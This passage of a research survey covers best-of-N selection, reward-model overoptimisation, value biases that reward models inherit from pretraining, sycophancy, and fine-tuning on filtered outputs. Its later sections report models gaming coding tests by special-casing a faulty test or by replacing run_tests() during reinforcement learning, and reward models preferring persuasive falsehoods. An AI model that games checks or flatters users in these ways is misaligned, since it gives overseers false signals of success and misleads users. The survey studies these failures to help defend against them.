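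Ganguli and colleagues also scored each conversation by the reward model's score for the chatbot's worst reply. On this measure, larger versions of the trained chatbot were safer, and at the largest size it matched the selected one. But the reward model had chosen the selected chatbot's replies and supplied the training signal for the trained one, so the tie shows mainly that both satisfied the reward model. The workers' ratings are more independent evidence, but they are noisy. When other people reviewed 1,000 of the transcripts, their agreement about which attacks had succeeded was only poor to fair.

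Only the trained chatbot's results are evidence about how a generator behaves alone, because the selected chatbot combines a generator with a reward model. Neither training nor selection stopped every attack. In one conversation in the paper, the selected chatbot first went along with a harmful request and started to object only as the conversation got worse.

### The winner's curse

The team never tried a number of candidates other than 16. With an imperfect selector, having more candidates makes it more likely that the winner is one the selector overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the highest bidder has usually overestimated it.

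The curse alone does not make answers worse. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and quality and error follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the winner's lead over the average score then comes from quality and half from error. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the winner among 16 candidates scores about 2.5 above average but is only 1.25 better than average. With 1,000 candidates, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Adding candidates therefore makes the winner's score overstate its quality by a larger amount, but the winner still gets better.

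For quality to fall, the selector has to be less reliable at the top of its range than elsewhere. Suppose it ranks 95% of the generator's answers perfectly, but gives its highest scores to the 5% that are worthless. If a worthless answer has a quality of 0 and the others range evenly from 0 to 0.95, selection has this effect:

| Candidates | Chance that the user sees a worthless answer | Average quality |
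|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 96% | 0.04 |

The generator is the same in every row, but the system is better than the model alone with four candidates and useless with 64. Someone who used only the 64-candidate system couldn't tell that 95% of the model's answers had some value.

### Up to 60,000 candidates

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-3 family. Because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and used the smaller models as selectors. They could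 then compare the selector's score for an answer with the gold reward, which they treated as the answer's true quality.

As N grew, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the selector's own score kept climbing. The gain in gold reward followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between answers with and without selection. The constant α reflects how quickly selection pays off at first, and β how quickly the selector's errors catch up. The researchers chose the formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

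According to the formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level when d is twice as large, where the divergence is four times as large. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, this takes many more candidates. If the peak came at 19 candidates, for example, the gain would disappear at about 8,100. A developer who used 100 candidates instead of 19 would then waste computing power but still have a better system than the generator alone.

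Larger selectors and selectors trained on more comparisons reached higher peak gold rewards. Changing the generator had much less effect on overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one initially wrote better answers and gained less from selection, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The gap between the selector's score and the gold reward was also nearly identical.

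Reward hacking in best-of-N sampling is evidence of a fault in the selector. The generator writes its candidates without any feedback from the scores, so the hacking shows only that the generator sometimes writes answers that the selector overrates. By contrast, a model trained against a reward model can learn to try to cheat its judge, as the term "reward hacking" suggests.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the experiment in 2026 with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and selectors with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters chose among up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. The researchers wanted to know how much selection a given amount of training data could support. In their theoretical model, the greatest possible gain is roughly proportional to

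√min(K, log M),

where K is the divergence and M the number of comparisons from which the selector learned. When K exceeds log M, further selection has nothing reliable to work with.

In the experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the best gain at each M closely followed the predicted curve. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. If the gain is proportional to √log M, a developer whose selector has learned from 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion to double the gain. That extrapolation is fragile because a curve using log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and it implies that a million would be enough. Either way, extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, and a developer can't make up for a poorly informed selector by generating more candidates.

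### Finding where to stop

Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-N, the average true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues call this the "inevitability of reward hacking", which overstates the theorem, because a selector that is accurate up to the highest scores never produces a decline. The theorem helps developers who need to find out how many candidates is too many, because if quality peaks, they have only one peak to look for.

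Their remedy, HedgeTune, requires a sample of answers with both the selector's scores and true quality scores. The true scores can come from a better judge that is too slow or expensive to use on every answer. HedgeTune converts the selector's scores to percentiles, written u and running from 0 to 1, and estimates the average true quality q(u) at each percentile. It then solves

∫ q(u) (1 + N ln u) uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0

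for N, where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The left side is proportional to the benefit of increasing N slightly, so at a peak it is zero. For the selector in the table, which overrates 5% of answers, the solution is 3.9, and HedgeTune would recommend four candidates.

The developer can also keep a large N and make the selection less strict. In soft best-of-N, the system picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. HedgeTune can tune λ instead of N.

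Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 answers that a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, wrote to a single prompt. They set each answer's true quality equal to the selector's score, except among the highest-scoring answers, where they made quality fall as the score rose. Even when this mismatch affected only the top 5% of answers, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N once there were about 50 candidates.

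For a more realistic test, they trained selectors with only 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Each selector then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where reward hacking occurred, tuning N or λ stopped the system near the peak of the true reward. Where a selector disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was no selection. Selection would then give users worse answers than the model typically produces, although people usually assume that filtering improves a system's output.

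HedgeTune finds the setting that is best on average, so it can't protect against errors on a prompt where the selector is unusually bad. It also needs someone to supply the true scores. This is easy for a mathematics problem, but for advice about a divorce it may not be clear whose judgement would count as true.

### Is best-of-N the best way to choose?

Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N might do worse than another way of using the same scores. Theorists have reached opposite conclusions about this, largely because they measure success differently.

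Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how far a system's average true quality falls short of some ideal system's. They prove that no method of selection can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than √C × ε. Here ε is the selector's typical error, measured as the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true quality over the generator's ordinary answers. C is the coverage coefficient, which is large if the ideal system's answers are ones that the generator rarely produces.

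For best-of-N, leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

C/N + ε√N.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, and the second term grows because they are also more likely to include overrated ones. With C close to 1, the best choice of N gives a shortfall of about ε²ᐟ³, and the researchers construct cases in which best-of-N can do no better. If ε is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is about 0.01, ten times the theoretical minimum.

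They attribute the weakness to N controlling both how widely the system searches and how heavily it relies on the selector. Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, controls reliance on the selector with a separate setting. It discards answers that score below a threshold and gives each remaining answer a probability that rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold, up to a fixed maximum. Once N is large enough, drawing more candidates can't push the result below a guaranteed level.

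They tested both methods on school mathematics problems, with the small model Phi-3-Mini as generator and four different reward models as selectors. Best-of-N used 8,192 candidates. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with the unselected model:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
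| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The same model wrote every candidate, so the difference between −5.6% and +13.1% is due entirely to the selectors. Someone who saw only one system's answers would misjudge the model's mathematical ability, underestimating it from the first system and overestimating it from the last. Pessimism helped mainly when the selector was weak. The comparison also favoured pessimism somewhat, because Huang and colleagues chose its best trust setting but did not tune N for best-of-N. Their theory predicts a small difference between the two methods here, since a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

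Sriraman and Block reply that average true quality is often the wrong measure. Adam Block is an author of both papers, so he is partly revising his own earlier view. Nobody observes a true numerical quality for a poem or a piece of advice, but people can say which of two answers they prefer, and reward models learn from such comparisons. Also, if a developer doubled every score, the typical error ε would change, but best-of-N would still pick the same answers. Sriraman and Block therefore judge the selector by the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order, and the system by its win rate.

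Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this standard, apart from a logarithmic factor, while pessimism can do much worse. Too many candidates still cause reward hacking, because the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to N times the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order. The proposed remedy is to draw many candidates and return a random one from the top 1/M. With M = 16 and 1,600 candidates, the system would choose at random among the best 100. This approximates a pass/fail filter that accepts one answer in 16, so drawing more candidates only locates the threshold more precisely.

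The two sets of theorems are compatible. In the hardest cases for best-of-N under the earlier theory, the selector badly misjudges a few rare answers, which hardly affect the win rate. Suppose a selected answer is slightly better than an unselected one 97% of the time and dangerous the other 3%. Its win rate is 97%, but its average quality could be terrible. Win rate is a sensible measure for a writing assistant, where a bad draft does little harm. For medical advice or requests for dangerous information, the severity of a rare failure matters, so average quality, which the earlier theory uses, is a more appropriate measure.

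Both theories describe the generator only by its coverage, so they don't address what it favours. A developer can therefore learn from an optimality theorem how to use a selector well, but a user can't infer from the selected answers that the model itself tends to give good ones.

### Judges that agree overall and choose badly

Developers often decide whether a selector is good enough to use by checking how well its scores correlate with trusted scores over a large set of answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can be badly misleading when the selector is a language model that grades answers.

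The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the study compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data. Across all the answers, the correlation was 0.47 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), which many developers would consider acceptable. Among answers to the same prompt, it was only 0.27.

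The overall figure was higher because some prompts tend to get better answers than others. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. A judge that gives higher scores to answers to easy prompts will agree with the reference scores fairly well, even if it can't pick the best of four answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N only requires the judge to pick the best answer to each prompt, since it never compares answers to different prompts.

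Landesberg measured the practical effect as recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieved. Recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of the problem was that the judge used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the comparisons between two answers to the same prompt were ties. In an example from the paper, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the average quality is 0.74 instead of 0.90.

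Easy comparisons can hide the weakness. When Landesberg included a deliberately unhelpful answer for each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the four serious answers. A developer who tests a selector on a mix of good and terrible answers may therefore learn little about how it will choose among sixteen reasonable ones.

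Five judges scored a smaller set of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, the overall correlation was higher than the correlation within prompts, but the best judge was much more useful than the others. Language-model judges are therefore not inherently weak at selection, and newer ones may well do even better.

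Asking GPT-5 which of two answers was better, instead of scoring them separately, reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. These figures are for choices between two answers, and some of the pairs were easy. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

A weak selector makes the selected answers better evidence about the generator. If a judge achieves only a fifth of the possible improvement, users see answers close in quality to a randomly chosen candidate. This applies only to quality as the reference scores measure it. The same judge might consistently prefer long or cautious answers, in which case the answers users see would be unrepresentative in length or caution but fairly typical in quality. Recovery doesn't measure such a preference, so a developer would have to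 compare the selected and rejected candidates directly.

The main test says less about selection from a single model, because its four answers came from two Llama models under different instructions and the judge was partly choosing between models. Landesberg ran a pilot with several answers from the same generator, as in ordinary best-of-N, but it used only 24 prompts and took GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main test, yet recovery was only 2.2%. The exact figure means little with so few prompts. If it is typical, a developer could use a judge with a high correlation to pick from four answers to every question and still show users answers hardly better than the model's first.

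## Measurements of the values built into reward models

When two answers are equally accurate, a reward model chooses between them based on its other preferences. Those preferences may come from the people who rated its training examples, from written instructions, or from the language model it was built on.

### The pretrained model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of language model affects what the reward model favours.

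Their approach grew out of a 2025 study by some of the same researchers, who had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This requires no generator, so the results reflect only the reward model. One developer had trained two reward models on the same human comparisons. The one built from Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built from Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

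Even a slight preference of this kind can decide which answer best-of-N returns. If a generator gave the two answers equally often, best-of-16 would almost always return "Love" with the Gemma-based selector and "Freedom" with the Llama-based one.

In the 2026 study, researchers compared ten reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public test of how well reward models choose between answers. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To infer values from the scores, they used lists of words that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

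The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing", and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", which suggests that the models weren't simply scoring certain words higher regardless of the question. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium effect. If the ranks follow bell curves, a random rank from the more favourable group would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time.

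These preferences are relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, on average. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

A second list covered moral concepts. When the question was about the best thing in the world, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same differences appeared when the question was about the worst thing. A model that valued authority should not also favour it as the worst thing, so the results for these three concepts are weaker evidence of values.

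The difference between agency and communion was already present in the language models. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to the same words, and found the same pattern even in the versions that had only been through pretraining. They also reversed the formula for ideal training, which multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), to ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. If p is a word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, that reward is β × log(q/p), plus a constant. The raw ratio exaggerates words that neither model would ever say, so they used

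½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

"Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and training settings. When they trained on a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models' word rankings was widest at the start. It then narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

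With a second data set, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data shrank the gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The source of the data made little difference.

Even that much data did not always close the gap. A reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another developer's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. However, that developer's training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values.

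Some of a reward model's preferences come from whoever chose its pretraining text, so a developer who trains one on human ratings may wrongly think that it represents only the raters.

### The people who rated the answers

Much of the research on how raters influence reward models concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data by 23 features, then tested which ones predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful answers.

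The researchers then examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared corrections with persuasive answers that endorsed the mistake. The reward model preferred the persuasive falsehood to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the falsehood 45% of the time. The test was severe because a similar reward model had picked each false answer from 4,096 candidates. The 95% probably reflects a preference for fuller answers as well as for agreement, since the bare corrections gave no details.

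A further experiment helps separate the selector's contribution from the generator's. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to write sycophantic answers and sampled 4,096 for each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, a selector that always preferred truthful answers returned a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because the generator had produced nothing better. The Claude 2 reward model returned one about 75% of the time, so the selector accounted for roughly 50 of those 75 percentage points.

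Choosing among up to 32 candidates had mixed effects when the generator had no instruction to flatter. Selection made the system less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat the user's mistakes. The same reward model chose less sycophantic answers when the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for the truth.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how selection can increase flattery on some prompts and reduce it on others. Let g be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for any other, and let F again be the share of the generator's output that scores below an answer. Best-of-N then changes the rate of flattery by

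N × Cov(g, Fᴺ⁻¹).

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate makes flattery more common if flattering answers are overrepresented among the top scorers. To measure how often reward models score flattery higher, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers endorsing a false belief and 64 correcting it for each prompt, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average on 30–40% of prompts. Flattery became more common on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, and less common on the others. The overall effect of selecting by reward therefore depends on what users ask.

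Later work also complicates the idea that raters simply like agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human preferences. The table gives the chance that the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the chance that it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

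| Data set | Who chose | All claims | True factual claims | Wrong moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers in the user's role | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was appropriate because the user was right. A reward model might still learn from such data that agreement is good in general, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train one to test this.

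The large figure for Chatbot Arena is consistent with a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own questions reward answers that match their misconceptions. The data sets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the conjecture is right. But it shows that "the raters' values" can vary greatly with who the raters are and what the developers ask them to do.

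### Written instructions

When the selector is a language model following written criteria, whoever writes the criteria also influences its choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that they thought were likely to encourage flattery, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write criteria for them. Their request did not mention flattery, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

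In one experiment, researchers trained copies of a small Llama model on a judge's scores, using criteria that either emphasised a value or favoured its opposite. Models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained with the opposite criteria. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 percentage points. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. These figures come from training, so they don't show how much the same criteria would change a choice among 16 candidates.

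### Whose opinions reward models favour

In *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), Elle compared seven open reward models with the views of 60 US social groups on 493 survey questions. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents, and measured how closely these percentages matched each group's answers.

The models matched some groups consistently better than others, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings of the groups, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and tended to match people with incomes under $30,000 better than people with more extreme political views. Elle did not investigate whether these patterns came from the raters or from pretraining.

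Converting a reward model's scores to percentages makes the results harder to apply to selection. If two answers score 0.1 points apart, the percentages are about 52% and 48%, and if they score 2 points apart, about 88% and 12%. Best-of-N picks the higher-scoring answer in both cases. A model whose scores differ only slightly could therefore seem to represent a divided population well, even though best-of-N would always select the same opinion.

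Elle also told the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group. This changed how well they matched the group very little, and often made the match worse. Instructions can affect a reward model's choices, as the explicit request for truthful answers did with Claude 2's, but a developer can't assume that describing the user will make the reward model represent that user.

Averages can also hide biases that point in opposite directions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and studied five closely. The leading models tended to prefer sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but favoured stereotypes about gender and professions. Across 24 models, RewardBench scores correlated positively with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but negatively with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). A developer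 who picks the reward model with the highest benchmark score could therefore reduce one bias and increase another.

### Models that judge their own candidates

If one model both writes and selects the candidates, the selector may share the generator's mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems with checkable answers and measured how much rejection sampling would raise accuracy if the same model or a second one checked the answers.

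Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of right answers. The accepted answers will be 82% accurate if the checker also accepts 30% of wrong answers, but only 63% accurate if it accepts 80% of them. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

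Shared blind spots may be only part of the explanation. Some newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check has fewer errors left to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Researchers disagree about whether models also favour their own writing. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that most of the model judges it tested favoured answers from a related model more than human raters and unrelated judges did. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices in which five older models picked between human and AI descriptions of products, papers and films. The models mostly shared a preference for AI-written text. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. A model's extra preference for its own text was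 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

Models' bias towards their own outputs seems to depend on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) notes that the bias is clearest when models judge the quality of free-form text. Hard questions can also produce what looks like this bias, since a model that gets a question wrong may approve the same wrong answer from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for wrong answers from an equally capable model. On medical questions about images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models favoured their own answers over other models' answers more strongly when their own were wrong.

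In ordinary best-of-N, all the candidates come from the same model, so an equal bonus for that model's own writing would not affect which one wins, but a preference for familiar text could. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models rated text they could easily predict higher than people did, regardless of who wrote it. A model with this preference would tend to select the most predictable of its own candidates, making the selected answers less varied but not necessarily better.

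A generator and a selector can also share values when they are different models built from the same base model. If both are built from Llama, for example, the generator may mention freedom relatively often and the selector may rank those answers relatively high. Selection would then amplify a tendency that both got from the same pretraining, so attributing it to either one alone would be misleading.

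### From single words to long answers

A one-word answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?" can name only one value, whereas an essay can praise both love and freedom. The essay's score also depends on the rest of its text. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model gave "Rome" its highest score as the capital of Italy. Adding "It is" before "Rome" lowered the score, as did adding "GA" after it, which changes the answer to a city in the US state of Georgia.

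Christian and colleagues note that earlier searches for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens found patterns similar to those in the one-word tests. This is some evidence that the preferences carry over to longer answers, but nine tokens is only about a sentence. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested more than 20 reward models on long answers and found that the models still judged these answers poorly. Their performance varied with the length of the answer and the position of an error within it. A preference measured on single words might have little effect on the choice between long answers if other features affect their scores more.

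The wording of a test can matter as much as the length of the answer. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used five reward models to score pairs of situations, one more pleasant than the other. When the prompt was a fixed question, the models scored the more pleasant situation higher 42–59% of the time, close to chance. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, they did so 69–79% of the time. The first result alone might have led someone to conclude that the models had no built-in preference for people's happiness.

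Christian and colleagues did not test their reward models on choices between long answers from the same generator, and such answers may not differ much in the values they praise. To find out how much the inherited values matter in practice, researchers could have a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model each choose one essay from the same sets of 16, and count how often the two chosen essays praise different things.

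## Experiments that train a model on outputs that passed a filter

Developers often fine-tune a generator on the answers that a selector picked, so that it will produce such answers without the selector. Experiments since 2025 show that a model trained this way can still have a tendency that the selector removed from the training text, because text that passes a filter can carry things the filter doesn't check for.

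### Distilling best-of-N into the weights

If the training works as intended, the generator acquires the selector's preferences. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained models to match the distribution of answers that best-of-N sampling returns. After training, a single sample should be about as good as the best of N, so the developer no longer has to generate N candidates for each question.

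BOND measures how far the model is from this target with a weighted average of two KL divergences:

(1 − w) × KL(best-of-N ‖ model) + w × KL(model ‖ best-of-N).

The first term is large if the model rarely gives answers that best-of-N would give. A developer can reduce it by ordinary fine-tuning on the winning candidates, but a model trained this way may spread its probability over too many answers. The second term is large if the model often gives answers that best-of-N would rarely give. Reducing it takes reinforcement learning, and a model trained on this term alone may give only a few safe answers. With w = 0.5, the researchers got close to the target on both measures in a summarisation task.

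The reward in the second term is essentially log F, where F is again the share of the original generator's output that scores below an answer. The logarithm makes the reward much more sensitive to changes in F at the bottom of the range than at the top. An answer that goes from outscoring 1% of the output to outscoring 2% gains as much reward as one that goes from 50% to 100%. The model therefore learns mainly to avoid answers that the selector scores low. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward hacking less likely.

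Developers can also repeat the process. If each of N answers is already the best of N, the best of them is the best of N² original answers, so ten rounds of imitating best-of-2 should give the same result as best-of-1,024. Suppose a generator refuses a dangerous request 10% of the time and the selector always prefers a refusal. With perfect imitation, the refusal rate rises to 19% after one round, 34% after two, 57% after three and 81% after four. Best-of-16 selection gives the same 81%, but the distilled model has no selector that someone could switch off to restore the original 10%.

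The practical version, J-BOND, compares one answer from the model with two from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of the model's earlier weights. The model learns to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers, and receives a penalty of log 16 if its answer is worse than both. An answer of median quality for the anchor is worse than both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is ¼ × log 16 = log 2. The log F reward would give the same penalty, since F is one half for that answer.

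On Google's Gemma 7B, J-BOND earned more reward for each unit of divergence from the original model than standard reinforcement learning did at any of four penalty strengths. The same reward model supplied the training signal and these reward scores, but J-BOND also did better in side-by-side comparisons and on public benchmarks.

Distillation also trains the selector's faults into the model. A model that perfectly imitated best-of-64 with the selector that overrates the worthless 5% of answers would write worthless answers 96% of the time without any selector, and it would then be fair to blame the generator for them.

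### Honest answers that taught a model to game tests

BOND trains a model on answers it might have given anyway to the same prompts. The outcome can be quite different if the developer generates the answers with one prompt and trains the model on them with another.

In August 2025, researchers tried this with GPT-4o-mini and simple programming problems. Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong, so the only way to pass them all was to write code that treated the faulty test as a special case. In the system prompt, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and said it would not be rewarded otherwise. With this prompt, the model gamed the tests 28% of the time.

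The researchers then kept only honest solutions. They sampled ten answers to each problem and used a language model as a judge to select those without special-casing. They also read many of the answers and removed two or three that the judge had missed, which left 146. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these answers with the original system prompt and another copy without it, then tested both on new problems of the same kind.

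The copy trained with the original prompt gamed the tests less than the untrained model did, but the copy trained without it gamed them significantly more, even though every solution in its training data was honest.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before its code. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote a correct function. The filter passed this answer because the code was honest. Across the training set, the reasoning mentioned the tests in 50% of answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and identified a test as wrong in 20%. With the system prompt removed, the copy was learning to think about passing tests without being told to.

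Several commenters thought the reasoning made the result less surprising, because the data was not really free of gaming. When one of the researchers checked ten answers at random, two had clearly suspicious reasoning, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. Another commenter pointed out that developers already deliberately generate answers with an elaborate prompt, then train on the answers without it, so that the model behaves as if the prompt were still there. The experiment's new finding is that some of the prompt's influence survived after the researchers had removed every instance of the behaviour it asked for.

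Commenters also disputed a comparison in the original write-up, which reported that training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much gaming as training on dishonest answers with it. A model trained on dishonest answers alongside an instruction to cheat may learn to cheat only when told to. Training on dishonest answers without the prompt produced the most gaming, so the content of the answers still mattered.

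Among other models, training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the prompt increased gaming in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already gamed the tests often. One commenter suggested that the data trains a model both to consider gaming and to decide against it. If so, a model that seldom considers gaming would mostly learn to consider it, while a model that already does would learn only to decide against it. This explanation fits the results.

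In every model, training without the prompt led to more gaming than training with it. The effect appeared in models that had not written the answers, so it must come at least partly from the content of the reasoning. Training on the code alone would show how much, and the researchers agreed that this test would be valuable. The experiment used only 146 examples and one type of task, so it shows that filtering by outcome can fail, but not how often it does.

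### Discarding every successful hack

Filtering can also fail when the developer applies it throughout training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to solve programming problems. The software checked each solution by calling run_tests(), but a loophole let the model replace this function with its own version. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to a problem, and training made the better ones more likely.

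In one version of the experiment, the researchers knew exactly which answers were successful hacks and discarded all of them before each update. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs, compared with every run when there was no intervention.

The explanation is that an answer counted as a hack only if it replaced the test function without also solving the problem. The filter therefore passed failed attempts to replace the function and correct solutions that replaced it needlessly, even though both contained the suspicious code. The correct solutions also earned the full reward.

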